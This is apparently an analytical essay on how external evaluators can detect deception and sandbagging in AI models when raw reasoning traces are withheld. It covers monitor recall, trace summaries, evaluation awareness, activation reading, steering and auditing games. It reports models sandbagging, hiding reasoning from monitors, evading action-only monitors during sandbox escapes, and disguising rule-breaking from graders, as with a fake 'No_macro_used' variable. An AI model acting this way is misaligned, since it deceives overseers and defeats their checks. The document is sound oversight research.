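Even developers with access to every trace sometimes have too few cases to estimate recall precisely. OpenAI, for example, tests whether models promise to continue work in the background when they cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol made such promises so rarely that each data point contained only two to five cases, and OpenAI called the apparent drop in monitorability highly uncertain. Even if every case had been caught, recall would have been almost as uncertain.

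It can also be unclear whether supposed cases of deception are real. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging. The test compared a model's answers with and without a prompt meant to induce sandbagging, using 30 samples of each. Any increase in the target behaviour with the prompt counted as an effect, although chance alone produces such an increase about half the time. Late in training, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, but the monitor seemed to be getting worse because it was marked down for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

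Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified late in training, and OpenAI treats results below that threshold as too unreliable to report.

Evaluators can create known cases by instructing a model to carry out a harmful side task. In early work on monitorability, METR (2026) used nine side tasks that would take a human an estimated 10 seconds to 2 hours, roughly. One was to install a package with a severe security vulnerability. Because the evaluator assigns the side task, they know what the monitor should find. However, a model instructed to misbehave may act and reason differently from one that misbehaves without being told to, so recall on planted cases may be higher or lower than recall on uninstructed ones.

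The other option is to collect cases that occur naturally. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions, against examples that staff had identified by hand. It treats the cheating rates found by the monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. People tend to find the conspicuous cases, so the monitor's recall on these examples is probably higher than its recall on less obvious ones.

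Without traces, this second problem gets worse. An evaluator who sees only actions and answers will collect only cases that are recognisable from them, and will then find that an action-only monitor catches most of those cases. The cases that only a trace would reveal are missing from both the monitor's flags and the list used to check it.

Even limited access to traces can help here. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator read the traces from some of the runs, and the evaluator confirms 40 cases of deception, 24 of which the action-only monitor had flagged. The monitor's estimated recall is then 60%, with a lower limit of about 46%, so 1,000 clean runs under the same conditions would support an upper limit of about 0.65% on the rate of deception. (Combining two 95% limits guarantees only about 90% confidence overall.) The true recall would be lower if some deception showed in neither the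 traces nor the actions, because the 40 confirmed cases would not include it.

### Are traces reliable enough to matter?

A developer might object that the trace is a poor guide to what a model is doing, so an evaluator loses little without it. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from 2025, when Anthropic put hints into questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their traces. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful because it doesn't reflect the reasoning that produced the answer.

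More recent results are similar. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. The suggestion shifted the model's answers, but the trace presented the conclusion as though the model had reached it independently. UK AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating in the trace. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. UK AISI concluded that neither reading traces nor asking the model afterwards is a robust way to find cheating.

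METR replied that unfaithfulness depends on how much reasoning the behaviour needs. It gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue and checked whether an automated monitor could tell that they had used it. When a model needed to write out reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this. A model doesn't need to write out reasoning to use a hint that states the answer, so it can use the hint without leaving any sign in the trace.

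Guan and colleagues make a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability. Someone doing long multiplication may not write down the step 2 × 2 = 4, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow the working. A trace can likewise leave out a lot and still reveal misconduct. It is unmonitorable if it omits the relevant information or presents it in a form the monitor can't understand.

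I find no reason in these results to withhold traces from an evaluator, but the results do limit what an evaluator can conclude from reading traces.

A trace in which the model plans to falsify a figure is stronger evidence of intent than a trace without such a plan is of innocence. How much weaker the second kind of evidence is depends on whether the model could have falsified the figure without writing the plan down. In the formula, an unreliable trace has a recall below 1, but its recall can still be well above that of the action record. An evaluator who has both can always use the action record when the trace is unreliable.

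### How detection changed during 2026

METR's reply is weaker the less models need to write out their reasoning. UK AISI measures this need by having models answer competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It then reports how long a strong student would take on the hardest problems that the model gets right half the time. In tests before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, Astra's figure was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

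The institute's December report had similar results. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Astra reached about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had exceeded about 6. Planning to alter a test or pick a wrong answer is much simpler than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, though skill at mathematics may not carry over directly to planning misconduct.

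OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. But even with reasoning on, Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of this difference to shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including more that are empty or nearly empty. When it compared traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests, though not in the one with the patients' suggested diagnoses.

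Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. To measure this, OpenAI gives a model a problem together with an instruction about its trace, such as to use only lowercase letters. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, none of 13 models complied more than 15.4% of the time. By September, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.5 had complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In UK AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Control weakens as traces get longer, and OpenAI does not yet know why newer models have more of it.

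These results measure what models can do when told to avoid monitors. UK AISI did not test whether Astra avoids monitors without being told to, and made no claim about its overall monitorability. Still, trace-only and action-only monitors can both fail against a model instructed to avoid them. A trace-only monitor's recall fell below 11% on Astra's sandbagged WMDP answers, and 45% of the sandbox escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting an action-only monitor.

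However, when OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with the full record always detected the work. This supports METR's view that complex reasoning remains visible. OpenAI also found that action-only monitors did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Withholding the trace may therefore hinder an evaluator less with Astra than with its predecessor, but partly because Astra's trace is less informative.

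Opinion at UK AISI seems to have shifted over the same period. In a personal comment on the institute's May 2026 report about the loss of oversight, Jordan Taylor called current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

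An evaluator therefore can't apply a recall figure measured on one model to another. The sandbagging monitor that caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors would have supported an upper limit of about 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs. With the recall OpenAI measured when Astra was instructed to hide its sandbagging, the limit from the same number of runs would be at least 2.7%. An evaluator who reports such a limit should name the model version, the monitor, and the known cases used to measure recall.

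## Choosing between raw traces, summaries and supervised reading

A developer that won't hand over every raw trace can still let an evaluator learn part of what the traces contain. It might release a random sample, let the evaluator read traces under supervision, supply summaries, or run its own monitor over the traces and answer questions about them. The right choice depends partly on what the developer wants to protect. For example, a company that fears copying has little reason to object to supervised reading.

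| Form of access | What the evaluator loses | Who could distort it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every raw trace, on the evaluator's own systems | Nothing that the model wrote | The developer, by altering the text or training the model to write harmless-looking traces | Nothing beyond what the contract and the evaluator's security cover |
| Random sample of raw traces | Rare cases outside the sample | Whoever draws the sample | Most of the text, which limits copying |
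| Raw traces on the developer's premises | Time, copies and often the evaluator's own tools | The developer, which controls the files | The text, which stays in the building |
| Raw traces in a sealed computing environment | Free reading, since only agreed results come out | The developer, by loading the wrong traces | The text, and possibly the evaluator's methods |
| Trace summary | Wording, detail and sometimes the reason for an action | The summarising model and the developer that instructs it | The exact steps a competitor could imitate |
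| Developer-run monitor that answers questions | Anything the evaluator did not think to ask | The developer, which sets the monitor's instructions and threshold | All of the text |

### All the traces or a sample

An evaluator that has every raw trace on its own systems can run its own monitor and go back to the traces when a new question comes up, as METR could with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, it has to read the traces carefully. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a trace in which a model acknowledged that it was hiding information from the user and planned a cover story. A monitor that flags only open admissions would miss another trace, in which the model described its concealment as offering "a different perspective" and never admitted any deceit.

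The main weakness of a random sample is that it can miss rare cases. Suppose a model deceives someone in 5 of 1,000 runs and the evaluator reads 100 traces at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is about 59%. If all 100 traces are clean, the upper limit on the deception rate is about 3%, ten times what it would be if the evaluator had read all 1,000 and found them clean.

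METR had even fewer traces for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. A monitor screened 51 of them first and flagged seven, which staff checked and found to be false alarms. The same monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it does equally well on real cases, 51 clean transcripts are still consistent with a sandbagging rate of up to about 7%. METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample.

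An evaluator who can read only a limited number of traces can learn more by reading all those from runs with suspicious actions and a random sample of the rest. The evaluator should draw the sample, and only after the runs have ended, so that the developer can't prepare the chosen traces. OpenAI's count of hidden reasoning tokens is a crude check for missing text. If the count is 9,000 and the supplied trace has 2,000 tokens, the evaluator should ask about the other 7,000.

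### What summaries leave out

Few studies compare summaries with raw traces, mainly because outsiders rarely have both. No published study appears to have measured how often summaries preserve evidence of deception.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), which had models run the buying desk of a simulated grocery wholesaler for 90 days and keep notebooks. In 91 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra recorded in its notebook why it had held back an order. None of OpenAI's reasoning summaries for those decisions contained an explanation. DeepSeek's unsummarised traces contained one in 43 of 45 cases.

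The difference is too large to be chance, but it compares different models. Bansal and colleagues could not see Sol's and Astra's raw traces, so they could not tell whether the summariser dropped the reasons or the models never wrote them in their traces. Someone who receives only summaries misses the reasons either way, and zero out of 91 implies recall below about 3% for this sort of content. These were ordinary business decisions, however, and a summariser might be more or less likely to report a plan to deceive.

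Summaries can also describe things that never happened. One contained the claim that the model had "generated some disallowed content" after a routine error in calling a tool. Across 208,012 traces, Bansal and colleagues found invented events in 0.35% of summaries overall and in about 1 in 150 summaries for Sol and Astra. At the Sol and Astra rate, six or seven of every 1,000 summaries would contain inventions. Not all of these would look like misconduct, but those that did could still outnumber the real cases if a model deceives in only 0.1% of runs. An evaluator who finds a suspicious summary should therefore ask for the raw trace before reporting the summary as evidence.

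Some summaries are empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three prompt settings, 50%, 20% and 7% of the summaries were empty, although the models used thousands of hidden reasoning tokens. An evaluator should count such runs as missing data, not as clean runs.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden traces were more detailed than the summaries shown to customers and that some traces contained passwords or personal data.

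*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured a related gap between the traces and final answers of open-weight models given questions with misleading hints. Someone reading only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged a hint's influence. A good summary of the trace should recover many of these. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the influence, so even a perfect summary would not have revealed it.

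Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's reasoning. A summary would probably include a long plan to deceive someone, but it might omit half a sentence mentioning a 50% threshold for unlearning, which an evaluator looking for sandbagging needs to see.

### Measuring what summaries miss

An evaluator who can obtain raw traces for some runs can measure the recall of summaries in the same way as that of an action-only monitor. Suppose the raw traces show deceptive reasoning in 40 runs, and a reader who sees only the summaries recognises 30 of them. Recall is then 75%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

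(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is the observed share (0.75), *n* is the number of cases (40) and *z* is 1.96. This gives roughly 60% to 86%.

For safety conclusions, the evaluator should use the lower end of the range for recall, the share of cases visible in raw traces that summaries also reveal. If summaries of another 1,000 runs show no deception, the upper limit on the rate is 0.5% at a recall of 60%, compared with 0.4% at 75%. If they show 12 confirmed cases, the estimated total is 20 at a recall of 60% and 16 at 75%, without accounting for chance variation in the 12. If no deception is found, the evaluator could write: "We read summaries of 1,000 runs and found no deceptive reasoning. Summaries may reveal as few as 60% of the cases visible in raw traces, so such reasoning could occur in up to 0.5% of runs under these conditions."

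That limit covers only deception that the raw traces would reveal. If about 12% of cases leave no sign in the trace, as in the study of misleading hints, the lower estimate of overall recall falls to about 53% and the limit rises to 0.57%. If summaries revealed deception as poorly as OpenAI's revealed the wholesaler's stocking decisions, recall would be 3%, and 1,000 clean summaries would support a limit of about 10%.

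The reader of the summaries must not know what the raw traces contain. The developer should deliver all the summaries before it learns which runs the evaluator will check, because otherwise it could take more care over those runs. It should also use the same summariser throughout, because a change would make the measured recall out of date. Anthropic's documentation warns that summarisation behaviour may change.

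Finding 40 cases of deception is the hard part, because an evaluator needs about 4,000 raw traces if the model deceives in 1% of runs. Most evaluators will therefore have to plant or provoke cases instead.

### Asking questions instead of reading

A developer can also withhold all the text and use its own monitor to answer the evaluator's questions. The evaluator might ask in which runs the model identified the correct answer and then gave a different one, and the developer would return a list of run numbers.

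The evaluator then finds only what they thought to ask about. In GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's traces, METR found odd phrases such as "code illusions", which the model used when considering a solution that might be invalid. Such phrases matter because a model that develops a private vocabulary becomes harder to monitor. Few evaluators would have known to ask about "code illusions", and a summariser might well have replaced the phrase with ordinary English.

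OpenAI's sandbagging tests on GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the choice of monitor also matters. A developer could get a reassuring result just by raising the threshold for flagging a run. The evaluator should therefore write the monitor's instructions, agree on the threshold with the developer in advance, and plant known cases among the runs without saying which they are.

Evaluators can also question the model. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original trace was still available to the model. The questions made misconduct easier to detect, but they helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new trace it produced while answering. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". Asking takes little effort, but an evaluator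 who can't see the new trace should give a denial little weight.

### Reading rooms and sealed environments

Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use document rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file. The same precautions would let an evaluator read raw traces without taking copies.

The main drawback of supervised reading is the time it takes. A trace of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, or 15 minutes of reading at a normal pace. One person would need 250 hours to read 1,000 traces, which is more than six working weeks. Supervised reading therefore suits a small sample unless the evaluator can run a monitor in the room and leave with counts and notes. Another drawback is that the developer can see from the file log which traces interested the evaluator.

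A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer loads the traces, the evaluator loads a monitor, and the enclave releases only results that both have agreed to share, such as the number of flagged runs. In principle, this protects both the developer's text and the evaluator's methods. However, Charnock and colleagues report that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them widely.

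An enclave also can't show that the developer loaded the right traces. If the monitor flags a passage, the evaluator may be unable to tell a real case from a false alarm without reading it, so the developer and evaluator should agree in advance on when the evaluator may read flagged passages.

### What the evaluator must know about a trace

In its assurance checklist for GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI for facts that testing couldn't establish. METR reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results were not misleading.

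The full checklist is not public. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed its specific language and some details among the redactions from the GPT-5 report. But METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning in its traces;
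- METR's measurements fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute;
- there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume (the summary names GPT-5 here, not the newer model);
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results;
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
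- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

The statement about training pressure matters most for reading traces. If training punished deceptive-sounding thoughts, their absence from a trace is weak evidence of innocence, and the same is true of stated good intentions if training rewarded expressions of honesty.

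Training with "no direct pressure" on the reasoning trace can still shape it indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that length limits give a model an incentive to reason less, and that a model may earn high rewards more easily by avoiding lines of thought that can end badly. An evaluator should ask whether any grader, filter or length penalty used the trace at any stage of training, and what it rewarded or punished.

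The evaluator also needs to know which version of the model wrote the trace. METR received two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days, and OpenAI later warned that a bug might have affected the results. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an arbitrary label is enough to identify a version without revealing anything about it. The developer should also disclose the reasoning settings, any text it removed or cut short, which runs had no trace, and what its own monitor flagged in the same runs.

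Evaluators should send these questions early. METR sent its checklist on November 5, received answers to the most critical parts on November 10 and shared a draft report with OpenAI on November 14, which left little time to follow up. Testing can't verify some answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers but said that checking whether later models had merely learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

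### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one where the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs the reasoning traces that the developer withholds. The evaluator also wants to keep its test questions private, but the developer's servers must receive them to run the model.

The developer's worries about copying and personal data are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass on know-how.

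Evaluators can reduce these risks a good deal. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. METR trains new staff with mock questioning, logs slips and near misses, and undergoes at least one security test or audit a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of controls at one point in time, not how well they work over months.

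Such controls can't erase what a researcher remembers, but they make it hard to argue that raw traces are too sensitive for METR to hold. To check a claim about deception or sandbagging, an evaluator with similar controls should get raw traces on its own systems. A small university group may not be able to match those controls. It could read the traces in a supervised reading room instead, which would protect the text and preserve more of the evidence than a summary would.

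Evaluators mainly worry that their tests will end up in training data, which would inflate later scores. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully held-out set. A stored trace can reveal more than a stored question because it may record which details the model treated as signs of a test.

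Evaluators can ask for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of the inputs and outputs. OpenAI says it provides this "where needed", but the endpoint METR used to see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces didn't have it. METR doesn't say whether this is why it read only 81 transcripts. An evaluator in that position has to choose between seeing the reasoning and protecting its tests.

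Zero retention also means that nobody can check a withheld trace later, because the developer deletes the text and the evaluator never had a readable copy. The evaluator could store all the encrypted copies that developers already send to customers, choose a random sample after the runs, and return only that sample for decryption. The developer would then see the evaluator's tests again only for the sampled runs, and the evaluator would get raw traces for measuring what the summaries missed. The developer would have to build a decryption service and keep the keys until the evaluation ends.

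## Adding access to the model when the trace may not show its reasoning

An evaluator with every raw trace can still miss reasoning that the model never wrote down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent, partly because reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

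When a trace may not show a model's reasoning, evaluators can look for other evidence of it if the developer grants access to more than the model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that evaluators should establish why a model behaves as it does, which requires looking inside it.

| Access | What the evaluator does | What it can test | Needs the raw trace? |
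|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Records the model's internal numbers while it works | Whether the model internally treats a task as a test, or its own reply as false | No |
| Trace editing | Stops the model partway, changes its trace and lets it continue | Whether a particular thought changes what the model does | Yes |
| Steering | Adds to or subtracts from the activations during a run | Whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of the test | No |
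| Reduced-safeguard model | Runs the same tasks on a version that refuses less | Whether safety training is hiding an ability or tendency | No |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model briefly on worked examples from the test | Whether a low score hides ability | No |

### Spoken and unspoken evaluation awareness

A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If it behaves well because of the test, the result reveals little about how it behaves in real use, but bad behaviour can still be informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour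 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

An evaluator can read the trace to find awareness that the model states, but unstated awareness leaves signs only in the activations, which someone has to translate before the evaluator can read them. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes one way to do this. One model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, so the text has to carry the activation's information.

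Anthropic used a translator of this type, which it calls an activation verbaliser, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It took readings just before each of the model's replies in its automated behavioural audits, having removed transcripts that openly mentioned a test. A grader then checked the translated text for signs that the model thought it was in an evaluation, and also checked what the model had actually written. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, gives the full split:

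| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| In the activations only (unspoken) | 6.5% |
| In the text only (spoken) | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Reading only the text would have found test awareness in 1.1% of turns, compared with 7.6% for the two methods together. But the activations could not replace the text, because the verbaliser clearly picked up the awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model said it was being tested. One possible reason is that the activations were read before the model replied, and it may sometimes have recognised the test while writing.

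The 6.5% also depends on how reliable the translations are. To check this, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from 465 transcripts of internal coding work. The verbaliser indicated awareness in seven turns, roughly 0.3%, so it seldom falsely indicates awareness during ordinary work. Anthropic cautions that false readings could be more common in high-stakes situations like those in its audits. A second tool, a probe trained to separate prompts that mention a test from matched prompts that don't, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, adds that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model that supplies the activation. An evaluator should therefore look for the same theme in several readings and confirm it with another method before reporting it.

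Activations can also provide evidence of intent. In one run, Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, but wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer to its task. No features linked to wrongdoing were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and the model then submitted that answer with a wider margin of error so that it would not look suspicious. In another run, the model used macros after being told not to, then added a meaningless variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbaliser's output described a trick to mislead a grader, but the model mentioned no such trick in anything it wrote. An evaluator with only the trace could have caught the concealment in the first run, but not the reasoning behind the variable in the second.

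Awareness has kept rising in Anthropic's newer models. It shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These are shares of transcripts, so they can't be compared with the 7.6% of turns above. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

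With black-box access, an evaluator can roughly estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 had already guessed it was being tested in the runs without the added line. If it had guessed in many of those runs, its cheating rate in real use could be well above 34%.

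### Changing what the model thinks about the test

To estimate the effect of awareness that arises without a hint, the evaluator has to remove it, for example by editing the trace. A model writes each word based on all the text before it, including its own reasoning, so changing the reasoning partway through a run can change what follows. The evaluator stops the run after the model writes something like "this looks like a test", deletes the sentence and lets the model continue. The evaluator repeats this many times, with and without the deletion, and compares the rates of misconduct.

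Apollo Research and OpenAI tested OpenAI's o3 model by removing or inserting reasoning about being evaluated. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo and the auditing organisation AVERI, reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed this reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

The two comparisons start from different rates, so each change should be judged against its own baseline. The rate rose by 11 percentage points in one case and fell by about 6 in the other. Changes produced by editing are better evidence than a correlation, which might arise just because awareness is more common in runs where o3 had no reason to misbehave. But editing can disturb a model in other ways, so anyone repeating the experiment should also delete and insert unrelated sentences of similar length. The model may also still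 recognise the test internally after the sentence is deleted, in which case awareness would have a larger effect than the experiment measured.

To edit a trace, an evaluator needs permission to read it and a developer system that accepts the altered version. The commercial services of OpenAI and Anthropic now reject or discard reasoning when a user has changed the text before it. A developer could make the edits for the evaluator, but the evaluator would still have to read the trace to decide what to cut.

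Steering avoids the text altogether. The researcher first collects pairs of prompts that are similar except that in one of each pair an agent recognises it is being tested. Subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other gives a direction, *v*, that roughly represents test awareness:

*v* = mean activation (aware) − mean activation (unaware).

During the evaluation, the researcher subtracts some amount of that direction from each activation *h*:

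*h*′ = *h* − *s* × *v*,

where *s* sets the strength.

Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview using separate directions for awareness of a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it also steered with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. Steering against awareness reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase came from cooperation with human misuse. Steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with steering, the early version misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

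That is fairly good evidence that the model was not hiding a strong tendency to deceive. It isn't conclusive, because some awareness may have survived: Anthropic had to keep the steering strength low, since outputs began to degenerate well above the chosen setting. The result also comes from the developer's own tests, which outside evaluators could repeat only if they could steer the model.

### Finding ability behind a low score

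A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the skill, because it refuses, or because it is sandbagging. Running the same tasks on a reduced-safeguard model helps to show which failures are refusals. If the ordinary version scores 20% and the reduced-safeguard version 60%, the ordinary version's score understated the model's ability because of safety training. Apollo Research thinks these versions could also reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training suppresses but does not remove.

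Access to a reduced-safeguard model does not rule out sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training that targets only open refusals may teach a model to appear to comply while quietly underperforming. A developer could therefore unknowingly give evaluators a model that sandbags.

Fine-tuning tests for this more directly. The evaluator takes a task the model failed, gets a correct solution from a person or a stronger model, and trains the model on that one solution. One example is too little to teach much of a new skill, so a large jump in the score on the rest of the test suggests that the model already had the ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this in an auditing game, in which one team builds models with hidden flaws and another tries to find the flaws without knowing how the models were made.

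### What teams found in two auditing games

In an earlier auditing game, in 2025, Anthropic had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to the programming interface did not. This result supports deeper access in general but doesn't isolate the value of activations, because the successful team could also study the training data. The game also included no harmless decoy models, so it didn't test how often a team with deeper access would wrongly flag a harmless model.

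The UK AISI game did include decoys. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a "password". Cedar imitated a much smaller model on almost everything, while Oak failed only at hacking exercises. The other three models were decoys that did not sandbag but had features meant to arouse suspicion, such as frequent double negatives or sudden changes of language. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

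The red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so they could do it without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues note that reading the models' reasoning therefore can't expose the sandbagging. This makes the game close to the hardest case for an outside evaluator, where even a raw trace would contain no evidence of sandbagging.

| Stage | What the blue team could use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
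| Trial game, five simpler models | Transcripts and prompts | 40 person-hours | Caught one of two sandbaggers, no false accusations |
| Final game, phase one | Transcripts, prompts and activations | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final game, phase two, same models | Fine-tuning as well | 80 person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

In phase one, the blue team suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether scores rose. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a small model's genuine mistakes. The harmless models' scores also rose with some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task.

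The activations contained a useful signal, but having them helped the team little because it couldn't tell good readings from bad ones. The team had trained deception probes, simple classifiers that score activations as honest or deceptive, by telling each model to play an honest or dishonest character and recording the difference in activations. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the team had no clean way to correct for that. On Oak, the probes failed the team's own validation, so the team ignored them.

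Fine-tuning exposed Cedar's sandbagging. Training on a single worked example sharply raised its scores, and the blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also withdrew its accusation against one harmless model. It had correctly suspected Oak earlier, but it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise and dropped the suspicion. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to catch it.

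Harmless models improved too, in one case by 10 points on a science test. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to show that a model is sandbagging, but this matters much less when the claim is that the model lacks an ability. If the score stays low after training, that is better evidence of inability. If it rises, the developer should not rely on the original score, whatever caused the rise. The trained score may overstate the original ability, since Oak would have gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. For a safety claim, that errs on the side of caution. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even though the training can't reliably detect it.

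The worked example has to come from the same kind of test. Training on other tasks worked against Cedar's broad sandbagging but would have missed a narrow sandbagger, and training against refusals raised neither sandbagger's score. The game involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to give a detection rate that evaluators could use elsewhere. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to.

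### How much activations add to lie detection

Goyal and colleagues tried to quantify how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and counted a reply as a lie if the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Further levels of access added a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words, then activations from one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output.

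The study scores each probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

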